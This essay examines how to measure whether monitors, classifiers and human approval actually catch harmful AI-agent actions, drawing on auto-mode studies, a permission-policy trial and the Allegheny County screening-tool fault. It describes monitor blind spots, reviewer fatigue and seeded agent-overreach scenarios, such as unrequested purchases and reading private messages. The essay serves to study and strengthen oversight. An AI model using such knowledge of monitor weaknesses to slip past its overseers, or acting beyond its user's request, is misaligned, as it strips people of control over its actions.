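If a company monitored 100,000 sessions with a perfect monitor and detected no incidents, the upper bound is 3 incidents per 100,000 sessions. The bound rises to 3.6 with a catch rate of 0.83, the figure from Anthropic's 52 actions, and to 60, or one session in about 1,700, with a catch rate of 0.05. A catch rate of 0.05 is plausible, because human reviewers caught only about 5% of planted dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A company with reviewers like these would need 1.66 million sessions without a detected incident to reach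 the bound that a monitor with a catch rate of 0.83 reaches with 100,000.

As the catch rate approaches zero, the bound grows until it exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. A company that has never tested its monitor can't exclude a catch rate near zero, so it has no bound, however many sessions it has logged. Even a rough test can provide one. If the test shows only that the catch rate is at least 0.70, the low end of the range for Anthropic's 52 actions, the company can claim a bound of 4.3 per 100,000.

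*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the digests and other texts an AI system sends its user, looking for internal errors that the system has turned into plausible prose. For example, the system had once written an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on captured error pages. The monitor raised no alerts in 12 observed days with its alerts switched on. Wu had committed in advance to treating a quiet period as absence of evidence, so he reported the monitor's precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) as undefined rather than 100%.

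Twelve quiet days would establish little even with a perfect monitor. The exact calculation, which such a small number requires, can't rule out a 22% chance of an incident on any given day. Wu's monitor caught all six old failures that its rules were meant to catch, but none of four examples of new kinds. Its catch rate for new kinds may therefore be zero, so the quiet days put no upper limit on how often they occur. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had also left no trace in the texts the monitor reads. In one of them, a program had stopped without any message.

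The number of monitored sessions also needs checking. For five days, an early version of Wu's monitor scanned only three disabled jobs while its daily log recorded success. Wu's software tests also added invented failures to the production record about three times a day for roughly two months. An outsider working from either record would have miscounted. Wu found the second problem only when collecting data to decide whether to switch the alerts on.

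The rule of three also assumes that sessions are independent and equally risky. If all 100,000 sessions ran under one configuration, they provide little evidence about what happens after the company changes it. If one customer ran the same harmless task 90,000 times, the other 10,000 sessions contain most of the information.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises a different objection, which is to relying on the upper bound at all. It argues that analysts should combine the zero with whatever else they know, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions when people use them in later calculations. Suppose a company has an old monitoring arrangement with a known rate of one incident per 1,000 sessions, and a new one with none in 1,000. The bound for the new arrangement is three per 1,000 even if its monitor is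 perfect, so a manager who compares the two figures will keep the old one, although the evidence slightly favours the new. The paper's advice is sound for a company making its own decision. An outside reader has more reason to start from the bound, because the company's prior knowledge may be hard to check and may include its own optimism.

The bound doesn't automatically cover unmonitored activity. If a company monitors a random 100,000 of its 400,000 sessions, the bound applies to the rest as well. If it monitors only customers who asked for it, or exempts whole categories of action as auto mode does, it needs a separate argument for the remainder, such as Anthropic's point about version control. It can also review a random sample of what the monitor skips. Finding no incident in 3,000 such sessions gives a bound of one in 1,000 if reviewers miss nothing and one in 500 if they catch half.

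### "It caught everything staff reported"

Suppose a company tests its monitor on real incidents that its staff reported and announces that the monitor caught 100% of them. The strength of this claim depends first on the number of incidents. If the catch rate is *s*, the chance of catching all *k* incidents is *s*ᵏ. For 20 incidents, this chance falls to 5% when *s* is about 0.86, so catching all 20 puts the catch rate above about 86% with 95% confidence. Catching five out of five puts it above only about 55% at the same confidence level.

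Either bound requires the reported incidents to be a fair sample of all incidents, and there is good evidence from hospitals that staff reports can fall well short of that. Inspectors at the US Department of Health and Human Services took cases they had already identified of harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and checked whether the hospitals had recorded them in any incident-reporting or surveillance system. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that half were missed. TechTarget, a trade publisher, puts the figure at 49% for October 2018, compared with 86% in an earlier report from 2012.

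Staff often hadn't thought of the events as harm, or said that recording them wasn't standard practice. HHS OIG attributes much of this to narrow definitions. Staff who work with an AI agent could fail to report problems for the same reasons. They will probably report a deleted database but may see a slightly wrong invoice as an ordinary nuisance.

Suppose that an agent causes 40 incidents and staff report the 20 most obvious. The monitor catches all 20, but only six of the others. Its true catch rate is 65%, below the 86% that the calculation seemed to guarantee. The claim is even weaker if staff learned of the incidents from the monitor's alerts, because the monitor could then hardly have missed any that they reported. A reader should check whether staff filed their reports before anyone looked at what the monitor had flagged.

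Researchers can also use two independent sources to estimate how many incidents both missed. The method is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

For a monitor and staff reports, the estimate is

total incidents ≈ (found by monitor × found by staff) / found by both

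If the monitor finds 30 incidents and staff find 20, with 15 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40. Together they have found 35 different incidents, so about five remain undiscovered, and the monitor's catch rate is about 75%. Because these counts are small, the 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, from 53% to 89%, which puts the total between the 35 already found and about 56.

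If a monitor caught everything staff reported, the formula gives a total equal to the number the monitor found, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. That conclusion follows only if the two sources are independent, so that the monitor is as likely to find an incident that staff overlooked as one that they reported. Often the same incidents are obvious to both. If the example had 30 more incidents that were too subtle for either the monitor or the staff to notice, the estimate would still be 40 when the true total was 70. When both sources mostly catch obvious incidents, the estimate is too low, so a reader can treat it as a rough minimum. But if staff stop reporting whatever they expect the monitor to catch, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

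## Comparisons inside one deployment

Suppose a company has counted its incidents correctly and finds fewer of them since it installed a monitor. To attribute the drop to the monitor, it needs to estimate how many incidents there would have been without it, using a comparison such as the previous month's count or the count among customers without the monitor. The more closely the comparison resembles the same deployment without the monitor, the better it supports a causal claim.

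The usual comparisons run roughly from weaker to stronger:

| Comparison | Substitute for the deployment without the mechanism | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The period just before adoption | That period was unusually bad |
| Users who chose it and users who didn't | The users who declined | The two groups already differed |
| Interrupted time series | The earlier trend, extended | Something else changed at the same time |
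| Staggered or withdrawn use | Teams still waiting, or periods with the mechanism off | Managers picked the order or the dates according to risk |
| Seeded tests | A planted case that goes through unless someone stops it | Planted cases differ from real ones |
| Random assignment | A group formed by lottery | Dropouts, or contact between the groups |

The order is only a guide. A long, steady time series can be more convincing than a small trial that half the participants abandon.

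### Before and after

Companies often adopt an oversight mechanism just after something has gone wrong, which makes the preceding weeks a poor baseline. Incident counts vary partly by chance, so a more ordinary month usually follows an exceptionally bad one, with or without the new mechanism. This effect is called regression to the mean.

Suppose a company's agent causes an average of four incidents a month, with only chance variation. About one month in 20 will have eight or more incidents, and the company has a 72% chance of at least one such month in two years. If it responds to that month by adding an approval step that has no effect, incidents will still fall, on average, from 8.7 that month to four the next, a drop of 54%.

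A health programme in Camden, New Jersey, shows how large the error can be. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients who had been in hospital unusually often. Admissions among these patients fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before they enrolled and the six months after. *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020) describes a trial that randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to ordinary care. Admissions fell by a similar amount in both groups. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme's patients and 61.7% of the others had been readmitted. The 95% interval for the difference includes a benefit of up to six points, which is far smaller than the 38-point fall.

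Sellers of health software make the same mistake, according to *Digital health tools and point solutions*. A vendor may enrol people who had a heart attack last year and take credit when their costs fall this year, although few would have had a second heart attack even without the software.

A reader can check for this in a deployment report by finding out why the company adopted the mechanism when it did. If an incident prompted the decision, a fairer baseline is a year or more of earlier records, or a team that had an equally bad month and changed nothing.

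### Users who chose the mechanism

In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The company's August 2026 report on the mode states that, among the Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it, "auto mode users ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). This appears to compare people who used the mode with people who didn't, and developers who want an agent to work unattended for hours may already have been shipping the most code.

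In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2018) measured this kind of bias by making both comparisons at one employer, the University of Illinois. They randomly divided 4,834 employees into 3,300 who could join a wellness programme and 1,534 who couldn't. About 56% of those invited completed the health screening. In the year before the programme began, these participants had spent an average of $1,393 less on medical care than the people who declined.

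When Jones and colleagues compared participants in a workplace wellness programme with non-participants, they estimated savings similar to those in earlier studies. When they compared the randomised groups instead, they found no significant effect on spending, and the 95% interval excluded the savings from the first comparison. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs* reports that a second trial, at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, also found no effect on health or spending, although employees there said they exercised more.

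When users choose whether to turn on an oversight mechanism, their choice could bias the comparison in either direction. A monitor will look more protective than it is if cautious users turn it on, and it may look harmful if users with dangerous work do. A company can test for both biases by comparing users who turned the monitor on with users who didn't, in a period before either group had it, as Jones and colleagues did with medical spending.

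A case study can also avoid the problem by comparing two arrangements on the same actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a second agent reviews any action that would go beyond a restricted area of the computer. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The reviewing agent rejected seven, and Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, so it stopped to ask the user three times, compared with 720 under manual approval. OpenAI reports a roughly 200-fold reduction in stops overall.

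Differences between users can't explain that gap, because both numbers come from the same actions. The 720 may be somewhat high, since Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users write rules that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt. The bigger limitation is that the comparison measures only interruptions, which a reviewing agent that approved everything would have reduced even further. To assess safety, OpenAI relies on separate tests with synthetic cases, in which the reviewer rejected 90.3% of overeager actions.

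### Trends, staggered starts and withdrawals

An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before and after a change. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They use 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart problems and the model

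*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X* + β₃*TX*

Here *Y* is the outcome, *T* is the number of months since the series began, and *X* is 0 before the ban and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the ban, β₂ is any sudden jump or drop when it began, and β₃ is any change in the slope. Earlier research suggested the benefit would come at once, so the analysis left out β₃ and tested only for a drop. Admissions were about 11% below the level the earlier trend predicted, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 16% after adjustments for season and extra variation in the counts.

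One bad month has little influence on a trend fitted to several years, so regression to the mean is less of a worry here. The main rival explanation is another event at about the same time. Italian hospitals, for instance, had been introducing a new diagnostic test for heart damage since 2000. This problem is especially likely at an AI company, which may release a new monitor and a new model in the same week.

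Lopez Bernal and colleagues also warn about changes in record-keeping that coincide with the intervention. A monitor almost always causes such a change because it finds incidents that staff used to overlook, so the number of recorded incidents may rise while the true number falls. The company can avoid this problem by tracking something it has measured the same way throughout, such as customers' refund claims. It should also decide whether it expects a sudden drop or a gradual decline before looking at the data, since someone who looks first can usually find a pattern that fits.

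A control series, which tracks outcomes the mechanism doesn't cover, helps separate the mechanism's effect from the effects of other events. For example, a software company might adopt a new model and, at the same time, start requiring approval for database changes but not for changes to its website. If website incidents fall as much as database incidents, the new model is a better explanation than the approval step.

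Staggered introduction gives stronger evidence. If five teams adopt the step in five different months, and each team's incidents fall only after its own start date, no single outside event can explain the pattern. The *Hotspotters Project*, a planned Dutch trial of care for patients with problems in several areas of life, uses this design with control periods of two to eight months. The longer periods let the researchers see regression to the mean before the new care begins. Randomizing the order also matters, because a manager who can choose will probably start with the team that has just had an accident.

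Anthropic's release of auto mode created a rough version of this design. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to choose it. Researchers could compare the change in harm after that date on the Pro, Max and Team plans with the change on Enterprise plans. That would be fairer than comparing users who chose auto mode with users who didn't, though large companies use coding agents differently from individuals.

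A company can also switch a mechanism off for a while. If incidents rise while it is off and fall when it returns, the change is hard to attribute to anything else. If incidents don't rise, the result is harder to interpret, because engineers may have learned from past rejections and kept working more carefully. Few companies will turn off a safeguard deliberately, but software faults sometimes have a similar effect, as one did in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

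### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the tester knows what would happen without the mechanism, because a planted case goes through unless somebody stops it. Each catch can therefore be credited to the reviewer. How much harm the reviewer prevents in ordinary work also depends on how often real cases occur and whether a later check would catch them anyway.

Airports run such tests continuously. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that security officers could work for years without seeing one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that project stored X-ray images of weapons onto images of passengers' bags. Many countries require these systems, and airports also use the results to identify officers who miss too many of the projected weapons. But some projected images look wrong, because they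 have visual flaws or because no real weapon would sit in a bag that way. An officer who learns to recognise the fakes could score well on them and still miss a real gun.

The same difficulty is worse for an oversight team, because the errors it most needs to catch may not look like errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Detection varied a good deal from task to task, while their confidence stayed the same. A company therefore can't substitute its reviewers' confidence, or the number of checks they carry out, for a test with planted defects, and that test needs to include cases from each kind of work the agent does.

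### Random assignment

Random assignment balances both known and unknown differences between groups, apart from chance imbalances that statistics can allow for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) combined random assignment with a seeded test. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

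One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. A third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, and those with model review blocked 53.9%. People who wrote rules blocked the fewest, about 40%. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Most of their rules were set to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

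Yan first assigned participants to all three groups at random, but later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone to enlarge it. This can weaken the randomised comparison because the later recruits may differ from the other participants, so Yan also reports the results without them.

Rule-writers approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them as prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. But rule-writers who chose "never" for private data saw no prompts about it, so that part of their count includes only people more willing to consider such actions. Yan rightly treats this difference in approval rates as an association, whereas the comparison of blocking rates includes everyone.

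The blocking rates also depend heavily on which actions Yan chose. In the group that reviewed every action, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Without the airport call, that group's blocking rate would be 68% instead of 60%.

A company that runs such a trial on its own staff also has to consider contact between groups. Engineers who share an office will talk about what the monitor blocks, and those who aren't monitored may become more careful. Assigning whole teams to each group reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

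### One dangerous command, judged twice

In an August 2026 study, Anthropic tested whether people or auto mode would stop more dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. Auto mode's classifier assessed the same commands.

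People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
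| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is 75 percentage points, far too large to be due to chance. Differences in the commands can't explain it either, since both sides judged the same ones. In this narrow respect the design is better than random assignment, because two reviewers can judge the same command if nobody runs it, whereas an employee can't both join and not join a wellness programme.

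The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. If the testers had behaved the same way with the classifier in place, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The other 110 would have gone through.

It is less certain how far the result applies to ordinary work. The testers had none of their own files at risk and might have read prompts more carefully if they had, but they also knew they were under evaluation, which probably made them more careful than usual. For people to match the classifier, their catch rate would have to be more than six times higher. It seems safe to conclude that the classifier does better on commands like these, but not that the gap would be 75 points elsewhere. In Yan's experiment, which used everyday actions and far more frequent overreach, people who had to decide on every action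 blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reach their fiftieth prompt may be fast clickers who would have approved the command at the start too. The decline would be good evidence of fatigue or habit if the vendor chose the command's position at random and counted everyone it assigned to a late one, but Anthropic doesn't describe how the vendor chose the position.

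It also doesn't give the number of different commands. If the vendor used only ten, the 1,053 judgements were little more than ten separate tests of the classifier, and its 89% is much less precise than it looks. The comparison also includes no harmless commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks commands it should allow. Anthropic's earlier test on ordinary actions only partly fills this gap, because it used different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

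The commands in the study were "clearly dangerous", and the classifier did far worse when Ji and colleagues tested it on requests that left the user's wishes unclear. The choice of commands matters more because the product's maker commissioned the study. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, so miscounting is unlikely, but a company can influence a result much more by choosing the test cases. Publishing the commands would let others repeat the comparison.

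The software developer Willison (2026) found the main result believable because people get tired of approving things, but pointed out that 11% of the commands still got past the classifier. He wanted more independent confirmation of a separate test in the report, in which an outside firm hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read.

### Harm in flagged sessions

The same report also compares sessions from real use. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database.

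Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. These sessions came from real projects, unlike those in the experiment. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the overall rate of harm were the same in both modes.

Here is a **hypothetical illustration of selection**, with invented numbers. Each mode has 100,000 sessions, ten of which involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all ten. They also flag some harmless sessions:

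| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful sessions, all flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 150 | 400 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 10 / 160 = 6.3% | 10 / 410 = 2.4% |

The harm is identical, and false alarms account for the whole gap. This could happen if the safety systems react to long sessions, or to sessions where the classifier has blocked something. The bias could also run the other way, in which case auto mode's true advantage is larger than measured.

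Anthropic adds that the gap held at every level of severity it tested. That doesn't rule out this explanation, because the extra harmless sessions would lower the auto-mode percentage at every level.

Differences in the work are another possible cause. Anthropic advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow this advice put some of their most dangerous work in the manual group, and an accident in that work is more likely to score 7 or above.

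To rule out the false-alarm explanation, Anthropic would need to publish the total number of sessions in each mode and the number flagged. Readers could then calculate serious harm per 1,000 sessions. A random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode would show whether the safety systems miss more harm in one mode than the other. To account for differences in the work, Anthropic could compare sessions of similar length on similar tasks, or randomly assign the starting mode for users who have no preference. Anthropic should also hide each session's mode from the grading model, although messages about blocked actions might reveal it.

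### Wording a causal claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) contains 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure the effect on human performance. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, but their advice on wording causal claims is also useful for oversight mechanisms. A causal claim should name the people, the task, the assigned condition, the comparison, the outcome, the period, and the size of the effect with its interval. It should also state that anything beyond that scope needs more evidence.

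Yan's main result fits this form well. During one simulated day, assigning US adults without software backgrounds to write standing rules, rather than approve every action, lowered the blocked share of unrequested actions by an estimated 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). An author should add that some rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended.

The guidelines also recommend a p-value below 0.005 for a new causal claim, instead of the customary 0.05, and graded words such as "suggestive" or "strong" to describe the evidence. By a rough calculation from Yan's intervals, the p-value is about 0.001 for the comparison with approving every action and about 0.012 for the comparison with model review. The second result would count only as suggestive.

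Authors should also separate the effect of being offered a mechanism from its effect on those who used it. If a company randomly offers a monitor to half its teams and a third of those teams switch it off, comparing the two halves gives the effect of the offer. Dropping the teams that switched it off would bring back the selection problem seen in the wellness programme.

The August experiment did not assign people to conditions, so its author can report only the observed difference. Auto mode's block rate was 75 percentage points higher than that of 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command in a test environment. Under the guidelines, the author should also disclose that the product's maker backed the study and say who controlled its design, analysis and publication.

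They warn that voluntary adoption creates severe selection bias, so the 25% difference in pull requests is only an association, because nobody assigned the mode at random. The same limit applies to the flagged sessions. Anthropic introduces those figures by saying its research suggests auto mode "leads to fewer harmful actions", but its data show only that serious unrequested harm made up a smaller share of the auto-mode sessions it flagged in May and June.

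## A natural experiment in Allegheny County

Few organisations will randomise what their overseers see, but an accident sometimes has a similar effect. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control puts some cases under one condition and the rest under another, and the researchers compare the two groups much as they would in a trial. This works only if the event is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. A power cut that disables the monitor in half of a company's offices may meet that requirement, but a fault that crashes the monitor whenever an agent takes on a long task doesn't, because long tasks are riskier anyway.

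One such accident happened in the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016 until February 2019, a software fault gave the office's risk-scoring tool wrong information about many families. Researchers later compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

### The tool and the people who overrule it

The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires it to investigate allegations of abuse. For most other calls, a screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor makes the final decision. Failing to investigate when a child is at risk does harm, but so does a needless investigation, which brings a social worker to the family's home and can end with a court removing a child.

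Screeners can look up hundreds of items about a family in the county's databases, including earlier reports and criminal records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses this information into a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates the chance that a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates, and another estimates the chance of a further report within two years if it doesn't. The screener sees the highest score from either model for any child in the household. If the removal score for any child is 18 or more, the tool flags the call for "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

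The screeners are the oversight mechanism here because they can overrule the tool. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues watched screeners at work and found that each assessed the family and formed a recommendation before running the tool.

### What the fault changed

The tool's live database queries sometimes returned zero instead of the true value, so a family with three earlier reports might appear to have none. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could open the databases and read the correct records. The county later recalculated the scores with corrected inputs, which gave researchers two scores for each call.

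*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2022 paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, counts the errors in the scores that staff saw when deciding whether to investigate a call. Staff made this decision for 10,946 scored calls between August 2016 and December 2017. The score they saw was correct for 22% of these calls, too low for 53% and too high for 24%. Most errors were small, and only 10% of the scores were off by more than five points.

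The flags were affected more, because a small error can push a score below 18. Of 2,849 calls that should have had a flag, 1,958 (69%) had none. The rule requiring a supervisor's approval therefore covered less than a third of the calls it was meant for. Another 41 calls had a flag by mistake.

The result resembled a seeded test with almost 8,500 wrong scores, except that the families were real and the staff did not know anything was wrong.

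### Did staff follow the wrong scores?

People who work with such tools can rely on them too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a recommendation even when available information indicates that it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they act on a mistaken recommendation. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when its advice would help.

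De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) first studied the fault, in an earlier paper with the same main title. The paper covered 11,802 calls and compared those for which staff saw similar scores. If staff had followed the tool, they would have investigated the same share of these calls whether or not the score was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others.

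Staff also investigated 66% of all flagged calls but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as evidence that staff were more likely to overrule mistaken flags. But if there were only about 41 mistaken flags, as in the later paper, the 95% interval around the 57% runs from roughly 42% to 71%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 2022 paper uses regression to compare calls with the same recalculated score. It includes 12,680 calls from before the launch and the 10,946 from after it, and adjusts for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. In simplified form, the model is

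log odds of investigation = *a* + *bS* + *cL* + *dH* + *eM* + *fF* + adjustments

Here *S* is the recalculated score. The other variables are 1 if the displayed score was too low (*L*) or too high (*H*), or if the flag was missing (*M*) or false (*F*), and 0 otherwise. A second regression covers 14,263 investigated calls and estimates the odds that the county later offered services to the family or reopened an earlier case.

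The table converts the main estimates into odds ratios, relative to calls where the correct score was displayed. An odds ratio of 1.7 would raise a 50% chance of investigation to 63%.

| What staff saw | Calls | Odds ratio for investigation | Odds ratio for services or a reopened case, if investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 5,836 | 1.7 (95% interval 1.5 to 1.9) | 2.8 (2.3 to 3.3) |
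| Score too high | 2,652 | 1.2 (1.1 to 1.3) | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.6) |
| Score too low, with the flag missing | 1,682 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Score too high, with a false flag | 33 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Staff investigated calls with misleadingly low scores more often than comparable calls with correct scores, and these investigations more often led to services. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that staff avoided errors of omission. They also find little sign of automation bias in how staff responded to scores that were too high, since investigations of those calls led to services at least as often as others.

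False flags, by contrast, raised the odds of investigation, and the resulting investigations led to services less often. Fogliato and colleagues call this a slight tendency towards automation bias where dismissal needed a supervisor's approval. The estimate has a p-value of 0.02, which misses the paper's threshold of 0.01, and it is based on a few dozen calls at most. The effect is still plausible, because a screener who would have to justify a dismissal may find it easier to let the investigation go ahead.

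The two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about the false flags because they use different comparisons. Staff investigated falsely flagged calls less often than flagged calls in general, but more often than similar calls without a flag. Both findings can be true if a flag influences staff's decisions without fully determining them. The second comparison is the better test of automation bias because it holds the recalculated risk constant.

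Staff didn't ignore the tool either. The share of calls meriting a flag that they investigated rose from 65% before the launch to 77% afterwards, while the share of other calls they investigated fell from 61% to 49%. Fogliato and colleagues found no similar shift between 2015 and early 2016. But most calls that merited a flag never displayed one, and staff investigated these about as often as the ones that did. Fogliato and colleagues suggest this may be because the displayed scores were usually still high, or because the tool made staff pay more attention to families' histories. Some other change in August 2016 could also explain the shift, though the researchers knew of no relevant policy change.

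### Was the fault like a lottery?

The odds ratio of 1.7 suggests that the calls with lowered scores were riskier in ways the recalculated score doesn't capture. If scores had been lowered at random, staff would have investigated those calls as often as others if they ignored the tool and less often if they trusted it, giving a ratio of 1 or less.

The fault probably explains why. Replacing a count with a zero changes nothing for a family with no history, so the fault mostly affected families with long records. Fogliato and colleagues could predict the size of the error from other data much better than by guessing, and they acknowledge that the fault wasn't random. The fault is therefore more like the monitor that crashes on long tasks than like the power cut.

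The evidence still refutes the claim that staff blindly copied the tool. If they had, they would have treated calls with the same displayed score alike, whatever caused the errors. But the evidence can't show how much a wrong score influenced them. A misleadingly low score may have discouraged some investigations, and the greater risk in those families may have hidden that effect.

The data on services help only partly. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that investigators don't see the score, so a wrong score couldn't sway them directly. But the outcome is known only for calls that staff chose to investigate. Suppose that 80 of 100 families with misleadingly low scores need help, and that staff investigate 60 of the 100 and find that 55 need it. About 92% of the investigations find a family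 that needs help, but staff have missed 25 other families that need it. The conclusion that staff avoided errors of omission therefore goes further than the 2022 analysis can support.

Later information may also have affected the recalculated scores. The county's records change as a case develops, and the person identified as the perpetrator at the time of the call may not be the one identified later. Fogliato and colleagues think this had little effect on scores. If it did matter, information added by investigations would have raised some recalculated scores, making the original scores look too low. The data would then show staff investigating "underestimated" calls more often even if they had no skill at spotting errors.

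### Correcting an error or never relying on the score

Staff may have made good decisions when the score was wrong without noticing the error. A screener who had already formed a view from the call and the databases could have kept it. That would protect the child just as well as noticing the error, but it wouldn't expose the faulty tool, and screeners remained unaware of the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the tool's inputs might have revealed the zeros. It might also have discouraged staff from checking the original records.

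Alternatively, staff may have distrusted the tool in general. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a 2023 paper, cites research that found the county's screeners had little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. General distrust would make staff depart from correct scores as readily as from wrong ones.

Results in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) count somewhat against this. (This Cheng is not the researcher who led the study of racial disparities.) While the fault lasted, the investigation rate was about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point on the displayed score, after adjustment for the details of the call. After the repair, it was 1.9 percentage points higher. Decisions therefore followed correct scores more closely than faulty ones, though the county had also introduced a new version of the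 tool in November 2018, which may explain part of the change.

A decision that agrees with the recalculated score can also be wrong. The models predict further reports and removals from home, not whether a child is safe, and those outcomes depend partly on how neighbours, teachers and the county itself behave. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* examines the tool's design choices as policy decisions, and the cut-off of 18 is an obvious example.

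Some staff thought the correctly calculated score could be wrong. In GroupLens' account of the disparities study, one worker complained that poor families on welfare get higher scores than similar families with private insurance. If that is right, a fault that erased part of a family's history may sometimes have made that family's score more accurate. Cheng and Chouldechova say they study patterns in decisions rather than the quality of those decisions, because good data on actual maltreatment don't exist.

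### Racial disparities

Several studies measure the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. Cheng and colleagues found a gap of 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for staff using it. Shortly before they presented the paper, the county advised them to use different data and exclusions. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the full analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and found gaps of 17.9 and 7.1 points.

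| Study | Gap before the tool | Gap for staff using the tool | Gap for the tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 8 | 7 | 18 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 11 | 8 | Not estimated |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because two of the studies count children and two count calls, and Fogliato and colleagues compare Black children with all others. Still, each study that estimates a gap for the tool alone finds it much larger than the gap for staff. The tool-alone figures are hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide. They also depend on the rule the researchers assume. Cheng and colleagues assume an investigation for every score of 15 or more, whereas Fogliato and colleagues keep the total number of investigations fixed.

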